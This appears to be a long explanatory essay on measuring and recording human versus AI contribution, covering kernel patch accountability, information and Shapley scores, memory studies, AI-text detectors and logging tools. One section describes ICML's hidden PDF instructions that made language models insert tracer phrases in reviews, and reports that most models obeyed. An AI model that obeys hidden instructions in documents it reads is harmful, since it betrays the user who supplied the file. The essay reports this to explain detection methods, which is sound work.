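A rule that one person is responsible for everything could make people check more carefully, or it could only determine who gets blamed afterwards. The 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite is some evidence that accountability can change behaviour. Kernel developers have good reason to feel accountable, because they work in public under their own names and depend on maintainers who remember who sent them bad patches.

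The review data are less encouraging but hard to interpret. Duma and colleagues found that most agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review, but where they could compare these with human-written ones, they found little difference in recorded review. A count of reviews also doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code or how many faults they missed, since a recorded review may be a single word of approval.

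Contributors appear to have widely ignored the Assisted-by tag, the only part of the kernel's AI policy that left a visible trace. This also gives some reason to doubt that they review every AI-generated line, a duty that leaves no trace.

Developers may, however, take the duty to review more seriously than they took the tag. Admitting to AI use risked criticism and gained them little, so they were tempted to leave the tag out. Skipping the review saves time, but it can embarrass them publicly when somebody finds a bug they missed.

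In October Torvalds submitted ten patches to stop processors from slowing one another down when many of them read the same file. Under his direction, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the implementation and tests and reviewed the code. He ran the speed tests himself. The New Stack, as quoted on Slashdot, reported that other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

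Torvalds's name was on the patches, and few people, if any, have more experience of the kernel or more of a reputation to lose. He still missed the fault, and the reviewers found it. This suggests that the author's responsibility is a poor substitute for a second person who reads the code. It doesn't show that AI code is worse, because programmers have always missed race conditions in code they wrote themselves.

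Signing for a patch also means less when the signer has little at stake. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so a contributor whose patch breaks something generally doesn't owe the kernel's users money. The usual penalty is having to fix the bug and being trusted less next time. Someone who sends one AI-written patch under an unfamiliar name can ignore both, and a maintainer will have to fix the bug instead.

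A volunteer who can't keep up can send fewer patches, but an employee may not be able to. The engineer who signed for 400 lines after reading half of them could lose their job over the double charge, which is a strong reason to read the rest. But if the employer expects forty such changes a week, the engineer can't read them all, and signing for them risks making the engineer a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Making employees fully responsible is likely to improve checking only if the employer also allows enough time for it.

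## Putting the human share into a number

When a company reports that AI writes 75 per cent of its code, it counts a closing bracket the same as the line that makes the program work. Researchers have proposed measures that try to improve on this. Some estimate how much of a finished text came from a person, and others how far a person determined a result, such as the number of faults a review catches.

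### How much of a text the prompt explains

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines the human contribution in terms of information. A language model can calculate how probable any text is, and the less probable the text, the more information it carries. A text with one chance in 1,024 of appearing carries 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10.

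The calculation has two steps. The model first works out the information in the output without seeing the prompt, written I(y). It then does so again with the person's prompt in view, which usually makes the text more probable and so lowers the figure to I(y|x). The difference is the information that prompt and output have in common:

I(x,y) = I(y) − I(y|x)

human contribution = I(x,y) / I(y)

Suppose a text carries 200 bits of information on its own and 120 once the model has the prompt. The prompt accounts for 80 bits, so the human share is 80/200, or 40 per cent. The remaining 120 bits are the wording and detail that the prompt left open.

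To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models write new versions from less and less material: the full text to polish, a summary, a title and, except for the poems, a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order for every type of text. They also fell when a model wrote a longer article from the same title, because the model had to supply more of the content. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit an existing text scored 93 per cent and one request for creative writing 16 per cent.

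Human judges agreed with the measure about which text had the higher human contribution in 96 per cent of 1,500 pairs. This is weaker support than it seems, because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than ten percentage points and told the judges to define human contribution as the information from the human divided by the total information in the output. The judges were therefore applying the measure's own definition by eye. Their agreement is good evidence that the formula fits the definition, but not that people would have chosen that definition themselves.

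The definition leaves out checking. Suppose two people send the same prompt and receive the same 200-bit text. One publishes it immediately, while the other spends a day comparing every claim with its source, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged. Both score 40 per cent, because the formula contains only the prompt and the output. Checking could affect the score only if it led to a correction.

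The same applies to someone who reads twenty outputs and picks the best. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that editing and selecting AI material may matter for copyright, and they warn against treating their score as a measure of creativity.

### Raising the score with random codes

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate this score. They asked models to write news articles from a title, and added eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, for the models to copy into the articles. With one model, the average human share rose from 55 to 75 per cent. In a smaller comparison, articles written from a title and codes scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas.

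The codes have this effect because each is nearly impossible to predict without the prompt and nearly certain with it, so almost all of its information counts as human. A text's overall score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by the information each part contains. In an example from Amin and colleagues, the body of an article contains 400 units of information and scores 40 per cent, while the codes contain 100 units and score 95 per cent. The whole article scores 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95, or 51 per cent.

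Amin and colleagues agree that the person supplied the codes, which someone might say in defense of the score. They consider this the problem, because the most valuable thing a person could contribute would then be text that is hard to guess and easy to copy.

The result also depends on how much of the prompt the evaluator has. One model's articles scored an average of 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the full prompt, and 15 per cent when it had only the request without the codes. An AI company with complete records and a teacher who can see only the student's request could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

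Even a complete prompt doesn't show who wrote it, because the user may have pasted it from another model. Suppose the true human share is 80 per cent if the user wrote the prompt and zero if a model did. Any single estimate will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the two cases. Amin and colleagues prove that this holds for any method that relies on the transcript alone, so a better language model would not help.

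Measures based on edits avoid these calculations but depend on their own conventions. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, includes two such measures. The Human Contribution Ratio is the share of words in the final essay that the student wrote. The Human Edit Ratio is the student's share of all additions and deletions, including deletions of ChatGPT's text.

Suppose a student pastes in 500 words from ChatGPT, deletes 300 of them and writes 100 new ones. The student wrote 100 of the 300 words that remain, so the contribution ratio is 33 per cent. The paste added 500 words and the student then added or deleted 400, so the edit ratio is 400 out of 900, or 44 per cent. The edit ratio gives some credit for judgment, since deciding what to cut takes thought, but a student who considers all 500 words carefully and keeps every one scores zero on both ratios.

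### Who decided what the work should be

A person can type every word of an essay whose argument came from a model. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method for detecting such influence by tracing who shaped the goals of a piece of work during a dialogue.

CoTrace uses a language model to divide a dialogue into small actions and label each one as shaping the goal or carrying it out. The model then lists the requirements that emerge, which are the smallest conditions that someone could check separately, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. CoTrace links each requirement to the message that introduced it and to earlier messages that may have prompted it. If the AI in the dialogue asks whether the traveller tires easily and the traveller then requests a rest stop, the traveller introduced the requirement but the AI influenced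 it indirectly. CoTrace adds up these influences to calculate each party's share.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11 to 26 per cent of the goal shaping, although they did nearly all the work. They rarely set the overall aim but had much more influence on the details. In chat conversations about data analysis, for example, they introduced 47 per cent of the requirements.

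In simulations where one model played the user, the assistant introduced 31 per cent of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70 per cent when the simulated user gave only vague directions. Users who write vague prompts therefore leave many decisions to the assistant, whether or not they mean to.

AI agents, which can act without discussing each step, introduced far fewer requirements than chat models did, only about 6 per cent of the requirements in data analysis. The method may partly explain this, because CoTrace follows explicit requirements, and an agent that makes a choice without stating it may leave nothing in the dialogue to trace.

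In the payment system example, suppose the engineer asked only for better handling of failed payments, and the model decided that the system should retry each one after ten seconds. If the bank had taken the first payment but failed to confirm it, the retry would charge the customer a second time. A line count doesn't show where the retry rule came from. Goal-level attribution could trace it to the model, but couldn't show whether the engineer had considered and accepted the rule or never noticed it.

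Seeing such an analysis can change how people judge their own contribution. Ten people planned a trip with a model, then rated their contribution before and after looking at the CoTrace results. Their average rating of how much of the work they had carried out fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One participant agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues note that the scores on the screen may have swayed the second ratings.

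People using the scores could also disagree widely about how to act on them. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and use the tool to review other students' AI conversations. The two reviewers saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student a mark of 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100.

### Sharing out 42 faults

Sometimes people want to divide a result instead of a text. Suppose a program contains 50 faults. A human reviewer working alone finds 30 of them, an AI checker working alone finds 40, and the two together find 42. If neither helps or distracts the other, both find 28 of the 42 faults, only the human finds 2, and only the AI finds 12.

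If the AI goes first, the human finds only 2 more of the 42 faults, about 5 per cent. If the human goes first, the human finds 30, about 71 per cent, and the AI finds the other 12. The faults and the reviewers' abilities are the same in both cases.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, removes the effect of order by averaging over every order in which the participants could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a participant's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With two participants there are only two orders:

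human: (30 + 2) / 2 = 16 faults, or 38 per cent of 42

AI: (40 + 12) / 2 = 26 faults, or 62 per cent of 42

Only this method has all four of the following attractive properties. It divides up the whole result, gives interchangeable participants equal shares, and gives nothing to someone who never adds anything. When people combine several tasks, a participant's share of the total also equals the sum of their shares of each task.

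In this example, the Shapley value splits the 28 shared faults equally, so the human's 38 per cent comes from 14 of those faults plus the 2 that only the human found. An equal split is a reasonable convention for dividing a reward, but nothing in the program or the review makes 38 per cent the human's true share.

The 5 per cent figure is right for a manager who already has the AI checker and is deciding whether to keep the human reviewer, because the AI alone would miss 2 faults. A manager who already has the reviewer and is deciding whether to buy the AI should instead count the 12 extra faults it would catch. These two figures can't serve as shares of the credit, since together they cover only 14 of the 42 faults.

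All of these figures weight the faults equally. If one of the 2 faults credited to the human would have charged customers twice, and the AI's 12 are misspelled error messages, the manager would be foolish to drop the reviewer. The calculation also requires data on what each would find alone, which companies seldom measure. A reviewer who knows that an AI will check the code may read it less carefully than one working alone.

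### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose measuring a person's responsibility by how close the outcome came to depending on that person's action. If N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). It is zero if the action was not a cause.

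If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1, since any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each supporter has a degree of 1/6, since five others would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote could change the result. These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports experiments in which the measure was better than two simpler models at predicting how people assign responsibility within a group.

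For each of the 28 faults that both reviewers find, the human has a degree of 1/2, because the human's find would matter only if the AI missed the fault. The degree is 1 for each of the 2 faults that only the human finds and 0 for each of the 12 that only the AI finds. The total is 16 out of 42, the same as the Shapley value gives.

The two measures differ over the 8 faults that nobody finds. These faults reach the public because both checks fail, though either check could have stopped them. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore gives the human and the AI a degree of responsibility of 1 each for every missed fault, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them half. Chockler and Halpern's measure seems better if each reviewer is supposed to catch every fault, since one reviewer's failure doesn't excuse half of the other's.

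A degree of responsibility does not depend on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given the information they had beforehand. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person holding it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They suggest that in legal disputes it may be better to use what a person ought to have known. Neither measure includes a person's intentions or the alternatives they had, so neither is a full account of moral responsibility.

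### How much the machine leaves to the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's influence over many decisions made with a machine. Their formula uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If Z is the final decision, then

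human responsibility = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once someone knows what the machine observed and recommended. The person's responsibility is zero if the machine's output completely determines the decision, and 100 per cent if the output gives no information about it.

Suppose an AI checker recommends accepting half of all code changes and rejecting the rest, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. A reviewer who always follows the recommendation scores zero. One who overrides it 1 time in 100, equally often for accept and reject recommendations, scores about 8 per cent, and one who overrides it 1 time in 10 scores about 47 per cent.

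The measure reflects how independent a reviewer's decisions are of the AI's recommendations, not how good those decisions are. A reviewer who ignores the AI and tosses a coin scores 100 per cent, while one who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends scores zero. A reviewer who studies every change and agrees with the AI each time also scores zero, as does one who approves its recommendations unread. Over a long period, the careful reviewer would catch some of the AI's errors and score higher, but the score may stay close to zero if the AI is very reliable.

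Douer and Meyer used the model to study weapon systems in which a machine classifies targets and a person decides whether to fire. They assumed that the person makes the best use of the available information, knows how good the machine is, and agrees with its designers about how serious each kind of mistake is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's responsibility falls below 20 per cent, even though the person always makes the final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has much influence.

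*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments in which people's behaviour matched the model fairly well. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' actual influence and the influence they thought they had. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a much better machine. They relied on it too little, so they had more influence than was good for the results.

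An average over many decisions helps little when an organisation investigates one mistake. After the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011, an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, since many warning systems give frequent false alarms.

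For single events they propose two scores. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how much from the machine. The other rates how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew at the time, and equals 1 if they chose the best available option. Separating the two is an improvement, because someone can have a lot of influence and still choose sensibly. But the second score falls exponentially with the gap in expected value between the best option and the chosen one, so it depends on the units in which the analyst measures value. A choice 2 units worse than the best scores about 0.14. If the analyst uses units half the size, the gap becomes 4 units and the same choice scores about 0.02.

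### The case against percentages, and what they can be used for

Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits between people and AI because such a number has no stable meaning unless its author specifies what it measures. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can give very different percentages.

They also point out that contributions can depend on one another. A mathematician may simplify a problem so that a model can prove a key lemma, which the mathematician then uses to finish the proof. If the theorem needs both contributions, each is worth 100 per cent when added last, because there is no proof without it. In the fault example, contributions added last covered only a third of the result. The Shapley value would give the mathematician and the model half each, even if the simplification was brilliant and the lemma routine.

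This is a strong objection to an unexplained statement that a work is "60 per cent human". The best reply is that a measure can still be useful if its author states what it measures and what it is for. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend always naming the text, the prompt and the model used to calculate an information score.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study in which experts revised an AI draft about climate change, reports two such measures. Retention is the share of the draft's content that survives in the final version, and indicates how useful the draft was. Intervention is the share of the final version that is new human work, and indicates how much the experts had to add. If 90 of a draft's 100 sentences survive in a final text of 180 sentences, retention is 90 per cent and intervention is 50 per cent. The figures don't add up to 100 because retention is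 a share of the draft and intervention is a share of the final version. An editor deciding whether to commission another AI draft could use both.

The other measures can also help with particular decisions:

- A company can use the faults that each reviewer adds last to decide whether a second check is worth paying for, provided it also considers how serious those faults are.
- Two contractors who have agreed to split a fee can use the Shapley value. Developers can also use it to find out which AI agents in a team are useful. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it as the standard for testing another way of assigning credit to three agents that work on a medical task.
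- Engineers can use Douer and Meyer's model to compare designs before building a system, and to find jobs in which a person would have a duty to decide but little influence over the decision.
- Writers and students can use goal-level attribution to notice which decisions they are leaving to a model.
- Researchers can use the information measure to follow trends across many texts, as long as they have the prompts and the writers have no reason to inflate their scores.

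Exams are a much less suitable use. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) proposes a system that would give examiners a score for how much of an essay is the candidate's. Candidates would have a strong reason to look for tricks like the random codes, and even without such tricks, a score of 70 per cent wouldn't show whether the candidate understood the essay. The examiner would probably learn more by asking the candidate a few questions about it.

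Measures of contribution are even less suited to assigning blame. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that the Shapley value and similar measures tend to assign more blame to whoever contributes more. A reviewer who handles most of the difficult cases could therefore receive most of the blame, however careful they were. Qi and colleagues would instead consider whether a person working alone would have avoided the mistake, and whether the AI passed the case to a person. If the AI kept a case that a person would have got right, they hold the AI responsible along with the designer of the system for passing on cases, though only the designer can explain the mistake and correct it.

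A low score also doesn't cancel a duty that someone has accepted. If the engineer approves whatever the model writes, the engineer's responsibility for the payment code is zero by Douer and Meyer's measure, but the engineer still signed off on all 400 lines. Before disciplining the engineer or changing the job, an employer who discovers this should find out whether the engineer had time to read the code.

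## What the record can show: memory, detection and logs

An employer who wants to know whether an engineer read the code can ask the engineer, examine the code, or look for software logs from the time of the work. Journals, prize juries and copyright offices have the same options. Most just ask, so their rules depend on people being honest and remembering correctly.

### How well people remember what AI did

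In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested the memory of 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant gave five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. They thought of the ideas themselves for four of the problems and had to copy them from a chatbot for the other four. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas, sometimes alone and sometimes with the chatbot.

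About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written it alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory. The table gives the estimated accuracy of their answers.

| Source of the idea and the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
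|---|---|---|
| Person produced both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI helped with both | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Person's idea, AI helped with the sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI's idea, person's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words claimed the idea as their own about 62 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have produced that error 50 per cent of the time. Their average confidence was still 80 out of 100, and their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. People also made the opposite mistake. When the idea was their own and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, they credited AI with the idea in 36 per cent of cases.

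Participants produced 40 of these ideas in one sitting, each a few words long and on a problem the researchers had chosen. A novelist would probably remember better who thought of the ending. In the second session, participants also saw their sentences but not the original ideas, which may partly explain why they did worse on ideas. But this was true for all four combinations, so it doesn't explain why they did so badly on the mixed ones.

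The results matter more for rules about who had an idea than for rules about who carried it out. Applicants for US copyright have to say who wrote the words or drew the picture, which people remember fairly well. If researchers have to disclose who thought of the research question, they must rely on the kind of memory that is least accurate. Someone who takes a plot from a model and spends a year writing the novel might sign a false declaration in good faith, so a false declaration is weak evidence of a lie. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that people save drafts and note where ideas came from as they work.

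### The hidden instructions at ICML

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) detected AI use without relying on anyone's memory. Some of the 2026 reviewers worked under a policy that banned language models. Others could use a model to help them understand a paper and polish their reviews. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy.

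The organisers then hid text in the PDF of every submitted paper, instructing language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. People reading the paper would not see this text. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, the review would usually contain both phrases. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

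The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers they had submitted themselves, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2 per cent of submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. The organisers later calculated that the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review was 1 in 10,000.

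Evidence of AI use is rarely stronger than this, but it covers only careless use. A reviewer could avoid detection by deleting the phrases or rewriting the text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so the true number of violations was probably higher than 795.

The phrases also don't show what a reviewer thought of the paper. One reviewer might have studied the paper for a day, reached a verdict and asked a model to write it up, while another might never have opened the paper. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Ye considers this the main weakness of relying on detection, because detection doesn't show which judgments the reviewer left to the model or whether the reviewer could defend them.

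That is a good reason not to treat the 795 reviews as bad, but it doesn't make the rejections unfair. The reviewers had agreed not to use a model, and the phrases are strong evidence that they used one. The same phrases would have been much harder to interpret under the permissive policy, which allowed some uses but not others. Rejecting a paper whose other authors had broken no rule is harder to defend.

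The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used hidden instructions later in the year, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed one after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had planted it to win a good review and at first rejected the paper. He argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had given it "overwhelming support".

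One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write without prompting. On its own, such a phrase is far weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. Hidden instructions will probably also catch fewer people each year, as reviewers learn to look for them.

### How accurate AI detectors are

Detection programs classify a text by its wording. They are now very good at distinguishing texts written entirely by AI from texts written entirely by people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested several programs on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple written instruction, also identified 97 per cent and wrongly flagged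 one.

Detectors are much less useful when a person writes a draft and AI edits it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model reword the abstracts of 642 published papers to improve the prose, which went beyond correcting the grammar. Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. After the model reworded them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent.

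Detectors mostly miss lighter AI editing. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in scientific writing, the best detector caught 26 per cent of passages in which AI had polished half the sentences, and 6 per cent of those in which it had polished a tenth. Its threshold was set so that it would wrongly flag only one human-written passage in 1,000.

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays. Of these, 700 use no AI, 200 write their own draft and have a model reword it, and 100 have a model write the whole essay. Pangram would flag none of the 700, about 129 of the 200 and about 97 of the 100, at the rates Karr and colleagues found for it on the older papers. More than half of the flagged students would have written their own draft. Every flag would be correct if the school had banned AI wording, but most would be misleading if it only wanted students to do their own thinking.

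Researchers have no agreed error rate for detecting AI in edited text, because they disagree about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model, including some in which the model changed only about 2 per cent of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. An institution that treats such intermediate labels as proof of AI use runs a greater risk of wrongly accusing someone. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counts, but many more from Pangram when "mixed" counts too.

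Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing, and finds that some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores while others gave them lower ones. The rate of false alarms on the same human texts also varied widely between detectors, so Pangram's low error rates are no reason to trust another detector that a university has bought.

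A "humanizer" is a program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through one, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4 per cent of them. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4 on AI text disguised in various ways, and its detection rate fell by only 4.9 percentage points on average. The newer version may be better at detecting disguised text, or the humanizer Karr and colleagues used may have been unusually effective.

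Conference organisers who ask a general-purpose model whether a review is AI-written could also learn who wrote it, even if they didn't intend to. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 15,136 confidential reviews from ICML 2020, and it correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of them.

### Detecting whose ideas they were

In August 2026 the AI-text detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he said. His editor, Paul Gigot, replied that what mattered was whether a piece reflected its author's original argument. An ordinary detector can't establish whether the argument is the author's own.

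Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to address that question. A language model first reduces a document to an outline of its points, and the detector then classifies the outline without access to the original wording. They trained the detector on a million outlines of web documents. They labeled each outline with Pangram's classification of the document, assuming that the ideas and the words came from the same source.

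In one experiment, AI models wrote documents from plans based on human writing. IdeaLens flagged 95 per cent of the documents when the plan contained only a topic, but 7 per cent when it contained a full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92 per cent of the documents with full outlines, because AI had written all the words. In another experiment, people wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68 per cent of them and Pangram 8 per cent. The writers had generally added their own events or details to the stories that IdeaLens missed.

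IdeaLens also rated the ideas in Druckenmiller's article as AI-generated, although Rajendhran and colleagues point out that this is no direct evidence of how he wrote it. The program detects ideas like those AI usually produces, such as unqualified claims and details that would fit any similar subject. A person can think of such ideas alone, or take them from a model and sincerely come to believe them. IdeaLens also has only two labels, "human" and "AI", and neither fits ideas that came from both.

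### A conference that combined scores with other evidence

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026, the track's rules allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains how the chairs used Pangram to enforce this limit on 969 submissions.

Pangram divides a paper into short stretches of text and scores the paper by the percentage of stretches it flags as AI-written. With stretches of about 300 words, 28 per cent of the papers scored 100 per cent. With stretches of about 100 words, only 2 per cent of the same papers did. A score of 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote the whole paper. The chairs used the shorter stretches, which make it less likely that one AI-written paragraph will cause the text around it to be flagged too.

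They rejected 178 papers. Of these, 77 scored at least 90 per cent, and 79 scored at least 80 per cent and had another problem, such as an author who had submitted several papers alone. The other 22 scored at least 50 per cent, and their authors had either denied using AI or made no statement about it. A paper that scored 60 per cent apparently stayed in the competition if its author had admitted using AI, so admitting it helped authors in that range, whereas under the Nebula Awards' rule it leads to disqualification.

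Another 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 per cent, and their authors had to prove that they had followed the rules. The chairs asked for an online version history with a copy of the paper from before the authors used AI, one from just after the largest AI edits and the final text. Authors also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. For these papers, the chairs used the detector to decide whom to question, which suits it much better than deciding who is guilty.

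### What recording tools capture

*Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the tools that can keep such a history automatically. C2PA, a technical standard, can attach a verifiable record of edits to a file. HaLLMark stores a writer's exchanges with a language model, and PrompTHis shows how successive prompts changed a generated image. A record like this can be valuable evidence, as Invoke's time-lapse video was for its copyright application.

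Sahni and colleagues built an image editor called Roop to find out whether a log matches people's own sense of what they contributed. Roop suggests changes to parts of a picture, and the user can accept or reject them, ask for alternatives or discuss them in a chat. The user can also mark an area and describe a change of their own. Roop counts the actions for each area and colours the picture to show where the user was most active.

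Twenty people edited a picture with Roop and then marked which parts they considered mainly their own work, mainly the AI's or shared. They saw the log only after this, and it reminded some of them of things they had forgotten. One person had marked the buildings as mostly the AI's work but wanted to change them to shared after reading the record of their own requests.

In other cases, people accepted the log as accurate but disagreed with what it implied. Eleven of the 20 distinguished between asking for something and deciding how it looked. One said, "I wanted zombies," but had no specific kind in mind. The US Copyright Office makes much the same distinction between an idea and its expression.

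The amount of activity was also a poor guide to responsibility. One participant repeatedly corrected the AI's suggestions for a street and felt responsible for the result. Another argued with the AI at similar length over a road, then gave up and accepted a version they didn't want. They considered the road the AI's work, even after seeing the log and remembering a request they had forgotten. A count of messages and previews can't show whether a participant's persistence succeeded.

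Some of the disagreement came from Roop's design. It automatically gave the highest score to any change a user initiated, and the researchers told participants that the colours showed human and AI effort. A better display might have provoked fewer objections, but it still couldn't have shown what the user had in mind but never typed.

### The argument that the information never existed

Imteyaz and colleagues proposed the workshop "Nobody Did This", part of a conference on cooperative work in October 2026, to discuss contribution dissolution, where nobody, including the people involved, can say who contributed what. In their view, disclosure forms, detectors and logs all assume that the facts exist and only have to be found. But when people develop ideas in conversation with a model, the boundary between their thinking and its suggestions may never have formed, in which case even a perfect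 log of the conversation would not contain it.

They planned an exercise to demonstrate this. Groups would receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every exchange with AI agents, and would have 30 minutes to answer four questions:

- Who had the original idea for the report's central framing?
- Whose position won when two colleagues disagreed?
- Which contributions survived after an agent reworded them?
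- Who should be accountable if the central claim is wrong?

The organisers expected no definitive answers from the log. They were also going to write the materials, so the exercise can illustrate their argument but can't test it.

The argument is strongest for the disagreement between colleagues. If an agent merged their drafts into a compromise that neither had proposed, perhaps neither position won, and no record could show that one did. The argument is also strong for the central framing. A log can show which message first contained the framing, but the person may already have had it in mind, or an earlier question from the model may have suggested it.

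It is weaker for the other two questions. Someone who compares the drafts can often see which points survived the rewording. An organisation can decide before the work starts who will answer for the report, so it doesn't need to work out accountability from a log.

Imteyaz and colleagues accept that documentation works when the human and AI parts stay separable, as when an agent only checks grammar. How often they do depends partly on how people organise their work. If a writer saves a finished draft before opening a chatbot, anyone can later inspect it to see what the writer had done by then. The version history that NeurIPS wanted relies on drafts saved this way, and an institution can require them from the start.

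Such a requirement rules out thinking through a problem with a model from the beginning, which many people find useful. Announcing it after the work is done is also unfair, because an honest author may have kept only the final file. NeurIPS told authors to keep documentation of extensive AI use and said it would consider equivalent evidence, but they had to produce a history for papers they had already submitted. A dishonest author can also generate a text on another device and save it as the "pre-AI" draft.

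### Matching rules to evidence

A ban on AI-written text can be enforced against careless people with little risk to those who used no AI. But a clean result from a detector doesn't prove that someone used no AI, since careful editing or software that disguises AI text may have hidden it. Enforcing a rule that allows AI editing but not AI drafting requires saved versions, because the final wording rarely shows whether the AI drafted the text or only edited it.

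Rules that punish only concealment are easier to apply. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) decided to reject papers that made extensive use of language models without disclosing it. The organisers can compare the evidence of extensive use with what the author declared, without deciding how much disclosed use is too much. This works for text, but an author who took the main idea from a model and wrote every word themselves would probably escape notice.

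Memory is least reliable about who had an idea, detectors for ideas are new, and logs leave out whatever nobody typed. Taking away a prize or a degree on such evidence would be risky. An institution that cares where ideas came from could ask people to submit a dated outline before they use AI, or supervise that part of the work.

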